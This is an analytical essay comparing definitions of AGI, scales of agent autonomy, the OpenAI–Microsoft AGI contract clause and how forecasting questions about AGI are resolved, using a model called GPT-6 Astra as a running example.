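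The revised test conditions look fair, although a company that proposes new conditions after a poor score invites suspicion. Chollet told The Decoder that developers may use general settings available to all customers if they report the settings and the cost, but may not use software built for the benchmark. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, so the earlier standard is still on record.

"As efficiently as a human can" is ambiguous too. ARC Prize measures efficiency by counting actions in the game. By that measure, Astra beat the median successful human player on 96% of levels and needed about half as many actions on average. But people were much cheaper. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, enough to pay human testers for more than a thousand attempts at a game. Counting actions is a sensible way to study how quickly something learns from experience, but a buyer choosing between a model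 and an employee would probably prefer to compare them in dollars.

ARC Prize acknowledged at launch that even a perfect score would not prove a system to be AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. In Dafoe's terms, the test is designed to make P(Y | E) high, so failure counts against AGI, but ARC Prize makes no claim about P(not Y | not E), so success cannot confirm it. Chollet suggested in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That judgment would depend on how imaginative the test designers are. ARC Prize is already working on ARC-AGI-4, which will test for invention, and hopes to release it in early 2027.

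### One system under four definitions

GPT-6 Astra is a good system to compare them on, because its launch came with the claim that the AGI era had begun.

| Definition | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Undecided | Evidence on performance across most paid work |
| *Levels of AGI* | At least Emerging, plausibly Competent or higher | The choice of tasks and of comparison group |
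| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not AGI if it misses even one point | Whether external memory counts |
| ARC Prize | Not declared AGI | Harder tests that it also passes |

Only the verdict in the last row comes from the people who wrote the definition, and the others are inferences. OpenAI's GDPval, a test built from real work tasks, comes closer to the charter's definition than any puzzle does. But OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes. Hendrycks and colleagues have published scores only up to GPT-5.

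The same progress counts differently under each definition. The steep rise in FrontierMath scores between GPT-5 Pro and Astra adds nothing on the psychological battery, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics at the level of a well-educated adult. It could lift a narrow mathematical system from Expert to Virtuoso or Superhuman on DeepMind's scale, but a general system would still need similar results in most other fields. It counts for little under the charter, since few people earn a living by proving theorems. Solving a known type of problem is also weak evidence of how efficiently a system would learn an unknown one.

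People can therefore report every result accurately and still reach the conclusion they want about whether Astra is AGI. They can support the claim by choosing DeepMind's scale and a generous comparison group, or reject it by choosing the battery and ruling out external memory.

### Judging the definitions themselves

Aguilera Briones designed a framework called DAF-AGI for choosing between definitions. It rates each definition on five criteria, according to how well it could settle a public dispute:

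- **Operationalisability:** could competent people turn the definition into a test and agree on the result?
- **Generality:** does it require ability across many different areas, chosen in advance?
- **Autonomy:** does it state whether the system must act without prompting?
- **Reference standard:** does it specify who or what the system must match?
- **Stability:** does the same rule give comparable results over time?

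| Definition | Operationalisability | Generality | Autonomy | Reference standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet and ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The framework has no total score by design, which avoids the averaging problem in the psychological battery. None of the four definitions rates high on stability. For instance, ARC Prize announced its new versions openly and in advance, but scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 can't be compared directly.

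The paper gives its lowest ratings to a fifth type, the loose claim that AI is AGI because it outperforms people at many mental tasks. Whoever makes this claim can choose the tasks after seeing the results. Aguilera Briones tests a version that says current systems outperform "a well-educated adult" on many tasks. This wording makes the claim sound like Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires an adult's abilities in all ten domains. But the evidence offered is only that AI outperforms people on a selection of tasks, which is much easier to achieve.

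Separately from the ratings, DAF-AGI audits who has power over a definition by recording who wrote it, who gains from a verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether any outsider can check or appeal, and who may revise it. The audit finds that a company wrote the *Levels of AGI* scale and that nobody except its authors has a role in certifying results. Psychologists developed the theory behind the psychological battery independently of AI, but Hendrycks and colleagues control the weights and the adaptation to machines. ARC-AGI is a public programme run by a nonprofit, though its designers control the tasks.

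Aguilera Briones is careful not to treat an interest in a definition as proof that it is wrong, and discloses a professional stake in wider use of the framework. The paper is part of a research programme arguing that countries that adopt technical definitions from abroad, including most of Latin America, need to be able to challenge them.

The ratings deserve caution because one author selected the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring, and nobody has tested whether other people would give the same ratings. ARC-AGI's "high" for operationalisability, for example, seems generous, because competent people can agree on a benchmark score but no score counts as AGI. The evidence about AI systems also dates from 2024 and 2025. The paper cites the 24% competition result as a reason why ARC-AGI did not support claims that AGI had arrived, but the 2026 winner scored far higher. The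 audit is less dated, because the institutions behind the definitions have changed much less than the scores.

### Would more evidence end the dispute?

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described what he called essentially contested concepts, such as art and democracy. People argue endlessly about how to use them properly, and every side can have reasonable arguments. Gallie gave several conditions for such a concept. Applying it credits something with a valuable achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can weigh differently, and it can change in unforeseen ways as circumstances change. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept and defends that use against theirs. All sides trace the concept to an exemplar whose authority they accept, and their competition plausibly helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

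AGI meets most of these conditions. Even people who fear it treat it as an achievement. The rival definitions weigh its parts (generality, skill, autonomy and learning speed) differently, and their proponents know about one another's work. The human mind could serve as the exemplar, because every definition above compares machines with people, but the definitions refer to different people: workers, skilled adults, a well-educated adult, ordinary players of an unfamiliar game. It is also doubtful whether competition among the definitions improves anything, since it has produced better tests but has also let companies choose whichever definition suits them.

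Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI fully fits Gallie's account but uses it to predict that evidence about capabilities won't settle the argument by itself. The prediction has held up so far. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from below 1% to nearly 100% within about six months, and its designers still declined to call the result AGI.

The prediction has a limit, though, because the main AGI definitions all compare machines with people, and a machine can in principle pass every one of them. Democracy is different, since a new kind of government can always reopen the question of what it requires. If a system could do all paid work better than people, score full marks on the battery and learn any new skill faster than anyone, it would count as AGI under any of these definitions. A few critics would still object, such as those who think statistical prediction can never amount to intelligence, but very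 little money or law would depend on their objection. More evidence could therefore end most of the practical dispute. The dispute is harder to settle before then, while systems meet some definitions but not others, as recent models plausibly do.

Agreeing on a definition of AGI wouldn't remove every disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that experts with similar training and the same information often disagree greatly about when AGI will arrive, even when they use the same definition.

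### Is AGI a milestone at all?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that people should stop treating AGI as an event. They think no AI capability marks a break comparable to the first nuclear weapon, which had an obvious test and immediate consequences. The economic effects of a new technology depend on businesses reorganising around it, which takes much longer than building it. Businesses, safety researchers and governments therefore learn very little about what to do next from a company's announcement that it has reached AGI.

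Astra's launch partly supports this argument. The AGI claim had no official consequences, whereas crossing OpenAI's separate threshold for hacking ability delayed the release. The argument is weaker for effects that don't depend on slow adoption by businesses. For example, an AI that could carry out AI research by itself might change the pace of progress before most companies had adopted it.

People who write contracts, plans and forecasts can reply that they still need thresholds because, for example, a contract must specify when a payment is due. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete thresholds for government planners, such as when AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. This is a good reply to a general objection to thresholds, but it doesn't show that any threshold should be called AGI.

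Hendrycks and colleagues list narrower milestones that could arrive before or after AGI. These include AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, AI that can carry out complex cyberattacks on infrastructure, AI that can do all AI research without people, and AI that can do almost every job more cheaply than a person. They also separate AGI from commercial success, and so reject the $100 billion profit test that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered. They point out that the iPhone earned billions without being generally intelligent.

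Several thresholds are also better than one because they can serve different purposes. Aguilera Briones notes that some false alarms are acceptable in a rule meant to trigger safety measures early, but not in one meant to settle a public dispute. A forecast needs something people can track over time. A single definition of AGI would probably serve at least one of these purposes badly.

### Levels for AI agents

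How much a model does unsupervised depends on how someone sets it up, however general its abilities are. The same model can suggest changes to one email or send a thousand overnight. Some researchers have therefore proposed scales for AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions towards a goal.

Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington proposed one of the clearest scales of agent autonomy in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). It defines five levels by the role the user plays. A business trip illustrates them.

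| Level | User's role | Planning a business trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the trip and asks the agent to compare two flights |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent share the planning and booking |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks the user about budget and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does the work and asks before risky steps, such as paying |
| 5 | Observer | The agent books everything, and the user can watch or stop it |

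This keeps the best feature of the driving levels, which is that people can tell from the level what they have to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang also treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable model can run at Level 1, and a high level is not evidence that a model works well.

Other scales mix capability with autonomy. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI used an internal ladder of five stages: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. "Reasoner" describes an ability, whereas "agent" mostly describes what a system is allowed to do with it. DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* does better by giving autonomy a separate scale, on which the AI is a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or agent. The paper argues that greater capability makes higher autonomy possible, but adds that people may prefer less of it. The terms could still cause confusion, because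 the AI is a consultant at Level 2 of DeepMind's scale, while the *user* is a consultant at Level 3 of Feng, McDonald and Zhang's.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, grades agents by how much control the model has over the program it runs in. At the highest level, the model writes and runs its own code. Astra did this in one ARC-AGI-3 experiment, writing maze solvers and planning tools for individual games, but it worked inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where its code could affect little beyond a puzzle. An agent that cannot write code but can access a company's bank account would rank lower, though it could do far more damage.

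Grading the user's role doesn't measure potential damage either. Two travel-booking agents could both be at Level 4 although one asks before every payment and the other only before payments above $10,000. The level shows that the user has to approve something, but a list of permissions would have to specify what. Like the driving levels, it also leaves out the setting in which the agent works, so an agent that tidies a test folder can have the same level as one that manages a hospital's records.

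Some boundaries are also less clear than SAE's. SAE separates Level 2 from Level 3 by whether the driver has to watch the road. Whether a user is a collaborator or a consultant depends on who is leading, which can change several times in an hour. Someone who routinely clicks "approve" without reading is officially an approver but in practice an observer, much as a driver who stops watching the road is still officially supervising a Level 2 car.

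The driving levels also specify what happens when a person doesn't respond. A Level 4 car must be able to reach a safe stop by itself. An agent waiting for approval can pause, which is usually harmless for a hotel booking. But if it pauses halfway through moving a company's database, it may leave the system in a worse state than if it had finished or never begun. A scale for agents would be more useful if it specified whether the agent can always reach a safe stopping point without its user.

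Feng, McDonald and Zhang improve on J3016 by proposing that an independent body assign the level. It would issue certificates setting the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its capabilities and working environment. Capability would then be evidence for what an agent is permitted to do, but not part of the level's definition. The certificate would need to cover the whole agent, including the software around the model, because a change in that software alone moved Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by 37 points.

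## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's definition of AGI had little practical effect in its charter, but OpenAI and Microsoft put it into a contract under which Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. The companies revised this "AGI clause" several times and dropped it in April 2026. Outsiders have seen only some of the wording.

| Date | How the parties would establish AGI | What would follow | What the public has seen |
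|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | The charter's test of outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Nothing contractual | The charter |
| 2019 | Almost the same words, in a contract | Microsoft's licence covers only "pre-AGI" technology | An announcement in 2019, the contract in 2026 |
| 2023 | Reportedly the same test, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft loses rights to OpenAI's technology | Press reports |
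| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and a panel verifies it | Some payments and rights end | The companies' summary |
| February 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged | A statement that omits the definition |
| April 2026 | AGI no longer matters | Nothing | The companies' summary |

### What each side stood to gain or lose

The clause began as a safeguard. OpenAI was a nonprofit that needed a lot of money for computing power, and it could raise some by licensing its early technology. Excluding AGI from the license would keep a company like Microsoft from controlling, and perhaps misusing, a far more powerful machine.

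Once the technology became valuable, the clause also gave OpenAI bargaining power. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, according to Fortune (2025), and stood to lose access to what it had paid for. Some OpenAI executives came to see the clause as a way to get a better contract.

By 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft disagreed about how close AGI was. OODA Loop, summarising a newspaper report, writes that OpenAI executives, including chief executive Sam Altman, believed they could soon declare AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark, yet Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause. If Nadella was right, an accurate adjudicator would never have triggered the clause. Microsoft may have wanted to eliminate a small risk of a very large loss, but it probably also worried that OpenAI would declare AGI even if the technology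 didn't justify it.

### From mission statement to contract

OpenAI announced the partnership in July 2019. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes its plan to "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI therefore used AGI as the boundary of a commercial licence. Willison points out that an agreement that depends on when AGI arrives needs something more concrete than the charter's definition.

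Lawyers in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft made the companies' 36-page agreement public in 2026 as a trial exhibit. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI's charter uses the same wording, except that it describes several systems instead of one.

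There was a reasonable case for leaving the term vague in 2019. AGI seemed distant, a detailed test might have looked foolish a few years later, and the companies could sign without settling a question that researchers couldn't agree on. But vagueness only postponed the argument until billions of dollars depended on the answer, when each side would have a strong reason to prefer its own reading of "most". The Musk v. OpenAI trial didn't settle the meaning either. Drew writes in *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom* that AGI was always in the background, but nobody examined it directly.

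### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on an unpublished 2023 agreement between the companies. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to. That total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave investors.

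The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* explains that the agreement added the $100 billion profit test to the requirement to outperform people at most commercially valuable work, so OpenAI would have had to meet both conditions. The words "only when" also make the profits necessary, not sufficient, although people often describe the agreement as defining AGI as $100 billion in profit. The profit test made a false declaration of AGI less likely and a missed or late one more likely, which favoured Microsoft.

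The test makes more sense as a rule about repayment than as a measure of intelligence. OpenAI had capped its early investors' profits, and the test kept it from declaring AGI to cut them off before they reached the cap. Nadella told the jury in Musk's case that the investments had worked out well "because we took the risk". Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, about seven times the roughly $13 billion it had invested by then. An investor hoping for such a return would want protection against an early declaration of AGI.

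Profit is a poor indicator of AGI, though. A product can earn billions without being generally intelligent, as the iPhone example showed. A company could also build AGI and earn much less than $100 billion, for example if three competitors built it in the same year and drove down the price.

The reported wording refers to the *ability* to generate profit, which seems harder to measure than profit itself. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder. If the test required actual profits, OpenAI could not have reached AGI under the contract for many years, whatever it built. If the test required only the ability to earn them, OpenAI could have relied on a sales forecast much sooner, and the parties would have been arguing about future revenue as well as intelligence.

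Because the agreement was secret, outsiders could not even be sure what would happen under it if OpenAI achieved AGI. A source told The Information that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. That is hard to reconcile with the usual account, in which Microsoft would lose its rights as soon as AGI arrived.

### The expert panel

OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure as a for-profit company. Fortune describes their negotiations, which lasted nearly a year, as the main obstacle to the restructuring. Microsoft used its leverage to change the clause. OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

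The companies also made less depend on the panel's verdict. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to research would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Research meant the confidential methods behind the models, and also included models that OpenAI intended only for internal use. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

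The panel improved on the earlier clause by taking the final decision away from the company with the most to gain. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* describes the earlier clause as a vague trigger that OpenAI alone could pull, and welcomes the panel as an outside check. The panel could block a premature declaration but, under the published terms, could not declare AGI itself. That design is reasonable if the main danger is that OpenAI will declare AGI too early, but it would not help if OpenAI had a reason not to declare it.

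The companies did not say who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. TechRadar asks who would choose the members, yet also suggests that the deal turned AGI into a formal technical milestone. Any such milestone was not public, because the companies did not publish a definition. The Decoder reports that Altman and Nadella made clear in a joint podcast that they shared no definition or timeline. An independent panel can correct for one party's bias, but it still needs a standard to apply. If the private contract contained only the charter's wording, the experts would have had to decide for themselves what "most" meant.

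The published summary describes the trigger in three ways. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last "until Artificial General Intelligence", its share of revenue would last until the panel "verifies AGI", and certain limits on its own AGI work would apply before AGI was "declared". The full contract may have defined these terms precisely, but the summary doesn't make clear whether exclusivity would have ended when OpenAI declared AGI or when the panel confirmed it.

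The time between the two could have been expensive. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a 2026 news report. If $50 billion of OpenAI's annual revenue were subject to this share, it would owe Microsoft $10 billion a year, or about $27 million for each day the panel deliberated. Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI would reduce the conflict only slightly. If the payments stopped and OpenAI's owners kept all the savings, Microsoft would lose $10 billion a year and recover about $2.7 billion as a shareholder.

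Critics also found it odd to attach so much money to a term that both chief executives had dismissed. The Decoder notes that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months earlier. Nadella had rejected the idea of companies declaring for themselves that they had reached AGI. Their scepticism may explain why they wanted a panel, but it is a better reason not to use the term in a contract.

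In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, one of Microsoft's main rivals in cloud computing. On 27 February, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement saying that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. This was useful to anyone worried that the deal had altered Microsoft's rights, but the statement did not give the definition, so the public couldn't tell whether it still included the $100 billion test.

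### A date and a cap

Two months later the companies removed the milestone. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, and these payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider.

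The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but it is safe to infer that the clause has ended. Willison read the phrase about technology progress as ending the clause, as did Field (2026) in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*. Brockman confirmed at the launch of Astra that AGI no longer had a contractual trigger.

The companies said they made the change for certainty, flexibility and greater predictability. Microsoft no longer risked losing its payments from OpenAI if AGI was declared, and OpenAI got a limit on what it would pay even if AGI never arrived. The limit was especially valuable to OpenAI because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors can value a capped obligation much more easily than one that ends when a panel recognises AGI.

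The companies did not publish the cap. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts it at $38 billion and expects OpenAI to reach it around 2028. At a 20% share, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion of revenue. If PitchBook is right, the cap will end the payments about two years before the 2030 date. PitchBook also warns that the terms after 2030 are undisclosed, so the companies may have to negotiate again.

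Field worries that OpenAI may now never have to announce that it has reached AGI. The public loses less than this suggests, because the old clause provided only for a verdict by unnamed experts using unpublished criteria. The more serious loss is the original safeguard, the 2019 plan to license technology only up to AGI. Since October 2025, Microsoft's licence has covered models beyond AGI, and a fixed end date in 2032 would not keep AGI out of a single company's hands if it arrived in 2027.

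Removing the trigger also made it safer for OpenAI to talk about AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's lawyers would have had to consider whether Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" counted as a declaration. Without the trigger, he could say it without putting any payment at risk. The same week, *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, an article in the Chinese business outlet TMTPost, reported that an OpenAI executive said the company was 80% of the way to AGI and expected an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. A contract with a clear test might have discouraged such statements, but the actual clause was probably too vague to have that effect.

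### When to use a date or a sum

When stakes are high and the parties disagree about what a term means, both may prefer a date or an amount of money to a capability test. Even a party that expects to win a dispute may accept a slightly worse deal to avoid paying lawyers, waiting for a verdict and reassuring investors. A date also doesn't require the parties to agree on whether or when AGI will arrive. Altman could expect it soon and Nadella could doubt it would ever come, and both could sign a contract that ended in 2030.

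The substitute works well when the milestone was a proxy for something simpler. The revenue share was meant to reward Microsoft for its early risk, and a sum of money does that directly. But the substitute is a poor fit when the capability itself is the concern, as with the original safeguard. If a developer must add protections once a model can do something dangerous, a fixed date could require them years too early or too late.

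The parties can also replace a vague capability with a measurable technical quantity. Under the October 2025 agreement, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI itself, its models had to stay within limits on computing power until OpenAI declared AGI. The companies set these limits well above what developers were then using to train leading models. Such limits are easier to check than a capability but track it only roughly.

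A vague milestone does less harm as a goal than as a trigger for payment. According to The Decoder, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have said they want a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and will "define what that means" at that point. This makes their success hard to judge, but no payment depends on it. If one did, OpenAI could use the delay to fit the definition to whatever it had built.

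Investors may still be using AGI triggers. Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes report in *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that Amazon's investment of up to $50 billion could depend on OpenAI either going public or reaching a "loosely defined" AGI milestone. GeekWire found two triggers in the filings: a stock market listing and a "Mandatory Funding Event", whose definition is redacted. After the latter, Amazon must buy all its remaining shares within five business days. If that event is AGI, the contract needs either an adjudicator who can decide very quickly whether AGI has been reached or a much clearer definition than any that OpenAI and Microsoft made public.

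## Writing resolution criteria for questions about AI

Every question on the forecasting platforms Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket comes with resolution criteria, the rules and source the platform will use to settle it. Metaculus awards points for accurate probabilities, Manifold runs markets in play money, and Polymarket runs them in real money. The platforms have to publish their criteria because strangers stake points or money on them, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft could keep most of their AGI clause secret because only the two of them depended on it. AI has now reached the level that several of the platforms' questions describe, so anyone can check how well the wording worked.

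### Common drafting faults

A forecast is ambiguous when its key term has several reasonable meanings. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the prediction comes without a definition, which is awkward because Benaich grades the report's predictions a year later. Of the previous year's ten, the report marked two right, five partly right and three wrong. LEAP, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI as a system that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as a person. LEAP's median date is 2050. Without a definition from Benaich, nobody can tell how much of the 23-year gap comes from different meanings of AGI.

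Ordinary language can also be ambiguous. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a forecaster's prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI proved dozens of theorems, the forecaster decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but later became less sure. For example, an AI might prove a result good enough for such a journal many months before any journal accepts it, and a person might write the paper.

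A question is underspecified if its criteria don't cover a situation that could well arise. Suppose a question resolves "yes" if a journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do. An article might find that the software makes fewer errors in business meetings and more almost everywhere else. The meaning of "fewer errors" is clear, but the criteria don't specify which settings count.

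Sometimes an event meets a question's criteria as written but isn't the kind of event the question was meant to cover. Forecasters call this a spurious resolution. For example, a question about whether a government will nationalise an AI lab could resolve "yes" if the United States took over General Motors to save its car factories, because GM had a division that researched self-driving cars.

The answer to a question can also depend on something its author didn't care about. For example, few researchers followed the annual competition for Angry Birds programs, so the answer to "When will AI beat people at Angry Birds?" depended mostly on whether a capable team would enter, even though the question sounds like one about how well machines reason about falling objects. This fault is known as a trivial pathway, and it produces what Dafoe calls a noisy indicator.

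Finally, a question may use a poorly chosen threshold. AI might be able to do 99.999% of jobs decades before it can do 100%, because a few odd jobs could be hard to automate for reasons of no wider interest. A threshold can also make the answer obvious, as in a question about whether the world will spend less than $100 trillion on AI research next year.

### Letter and spirit

In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Gil (2021) distinguishes ambiguous questions from misaligned ones. An ambiguous question could resolve in more than one way on the same facts. A misaligned question may have a clear answer, but not to what the question's author wanted to know. Gil's example is a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile, whose rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile, but the department declined to comment, so the market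 resolved "no".

When a question's wording doesn't match what its author meant to ask, forecasters who expect the mismatch will predict based on the wording, so the author gets a forecast of something else. Those who miss it will answer the intended question, which gives the author the right information, but they lose points or money when the question resolves. Gil thinks the mismatch in the missile case mostly hurt the traders.

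Large stakes can widen the gap between the wording of resolution criteria and their intent. Gil quotes an account of a Polymarket market on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. The rules compared his account's total at the start and end of the week, so deleted tweets reduced the count. Someone paid him a few hundred dollars on a live stream and offered more if he deleted tweets, which he did. At least one trader made $30,000. A company that cared about a market on its own AI model could spend much more.

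The usual advice is to word resolution criteria tightly, and Metaculus's guidelines, which Gil reproduces, tell question writers to leave little room for discretion. This protects forecasters from an adjudicator who is biased or hard to predict, but it also prevents a good adjudicator from correcting for an indicator that turns out to be poor. The risk is greater for long-running questions, since nobody in 2020 could foresee what would be easy to test in 2026. Gil therefore suggests that some ambiguity can help if the indicator seems likely to diverge from what the question is meant to measure and people trust the adjudicator.

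A question can be worded very tightly if it asks about a company's statements rather than its technology. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI, and the question resolved "no". That was easy to check, though it measured OpenAI's publicity more than GPT-5's capabilities. Even this wording could have led to a dispute a year later, because Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era", without an official declaration from the company, could support either answer.

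Resolution criteria can combine a fixed test with expert judgment. One early question asked whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021, using a set of problems that DeepMind had published. It would also resolve "yes" if a council of experts thought it 95% likely that a competent lab could reach that score by trying, or if they were 95% confident that a model had done something equally impressive on another test. With these alternatives, the outcome no longer depends on whether anyone runs one particular test, but forecasters have to predict the council's judgment as well as the technology.

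### The weaker AGI question

Metaculus has two long-running questions on general AI, and journalists and researchers often quote their median predictions as forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Anthony (2020) posed the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020.

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the full criteria. They require a single system to do four things that are easy for a typical college-educated person.

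| Requirement | What it stands in for | Difficulty now |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize | Conversation | The contest no longer runs |
| Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Common sense | Slight |
| Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams | Reasoning without memorised answers | Nobody can easily verify the training data |
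| Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Learning a new task | Few developers have a reason to try |

The Loebner Prize was an annual contest for chatbots that last ran in 2019, so no system can win its Silver Prize. Whoever resolves the question has to decide whether another test is close enough. GPT-4.5 fooled interrogators in 73% of its games in San Diego, which is probably sufficient, but those conversations lasted only five minutes and the criteria don't specify how long the conversations must be.

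A Winograd schema is a sentence in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The jug wouldn't fit in the cupboard because it was too tall", "it" is the jug. If "tall" is changed to "low", "it" is the cupboard. The Winograd clause has aged fairly well because it accepts any comparable set of problems on which people score at least 90%, so it doesn't depend on one test staying in use.

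The SAT clause has aged much worse. A score of 600, enough for the 75th percentile in 2016, is no longer remarkable for a machine. The clause sensibly limits the number of SAT exams in the training data to rule out memorised answers, but developers now train on much of the public internet, which contains many old SAT exams. A developer would have to find and remove them, or at least count them, and a forecasting question gives it little reason to do so. The problem grows every year because the clause specifies exams from about 2015 to 2020, and copies of those exams keep spreading. If the clause had required an exam first published after the model finished training, it would have needed no information from the developer.

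At the end of 2024, the Metaculus question *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT* had closed and was awaiting resolution. The community had put the chance of "yes" at just 70%, which may reflect doubts about the question's wording as well as about AI's abilities.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1980s Atari game, a player can go a long time without scoring, so a program that learns from its score gets little guidance. The criteria's limit on practice time made this a demanding test in 2020, when researchers expected a game-playing program to start with no knowledge of the game. A language model may already have read a complete walkthrough. Because the criteria limit hours of play but not prior knowledge, such a model could satisfy them without learning much during the game.

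Whether the Atari clause is met now seems to depend mostly on how much attention the game gets. Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence of the ability the clause stands in for, although those games don't require quick reactions. Few people still follow the Atari game. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which allows less than half an hour of practice, had attracted 62 forecasters by November 2025, compared with about 1,700 for the AGI question.

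Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a February 2026 post in which Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, counted three of the four requirements as met and only the Atari game as outstanding. He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. This is a fair summary of what AI could do, but it doesn't show that the criteria were three-quarters satisfied, because the question requires one "unified" system that can, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem and describe what it sees while playing the game. One current model could probably do all of this, but someone would have to demonstrate it.

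Traders on the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* noticed the same obstacles. One bet against it because of the Atari game and the "unified" clause. Another would not bet because the market relied on agreement among "industry experts", whom the trader considered biased.

Developers can settle the question more easily with a "confident credible statement" that their system could meet the criteria. A blog post from OpenAI or Google would therefore be enough, but to be accurate it would have to include a statement about SAT exams in the training data.

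The question resolves to the day when the developers first publicly described the successful system and its abilities, even if the adjudicators only recognise later that it qualified. If they decide in 2028 that a model announced in 2026 qualified, the answer will be the 2026 date. A forecaster who suspects an existing model could already pass should therefore assign some probability to dates in the past.

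### The stronger AGI question

Metaculus opened its harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, in August 2020. Manifold's question of the same name copies an older version of the criteria, which again require a single system to do four things.

This version of the Turing test lasts two hours, allows images and audio, and has judges who try to expose the machine with difficult questions. The difficult questions remove the main weakness of the San Diego test, where most interrogators made small talk. One successful demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed. But somebody would have to organise and pay for it, and a company selling an office assistant gains little from showing that its product can pass as human.

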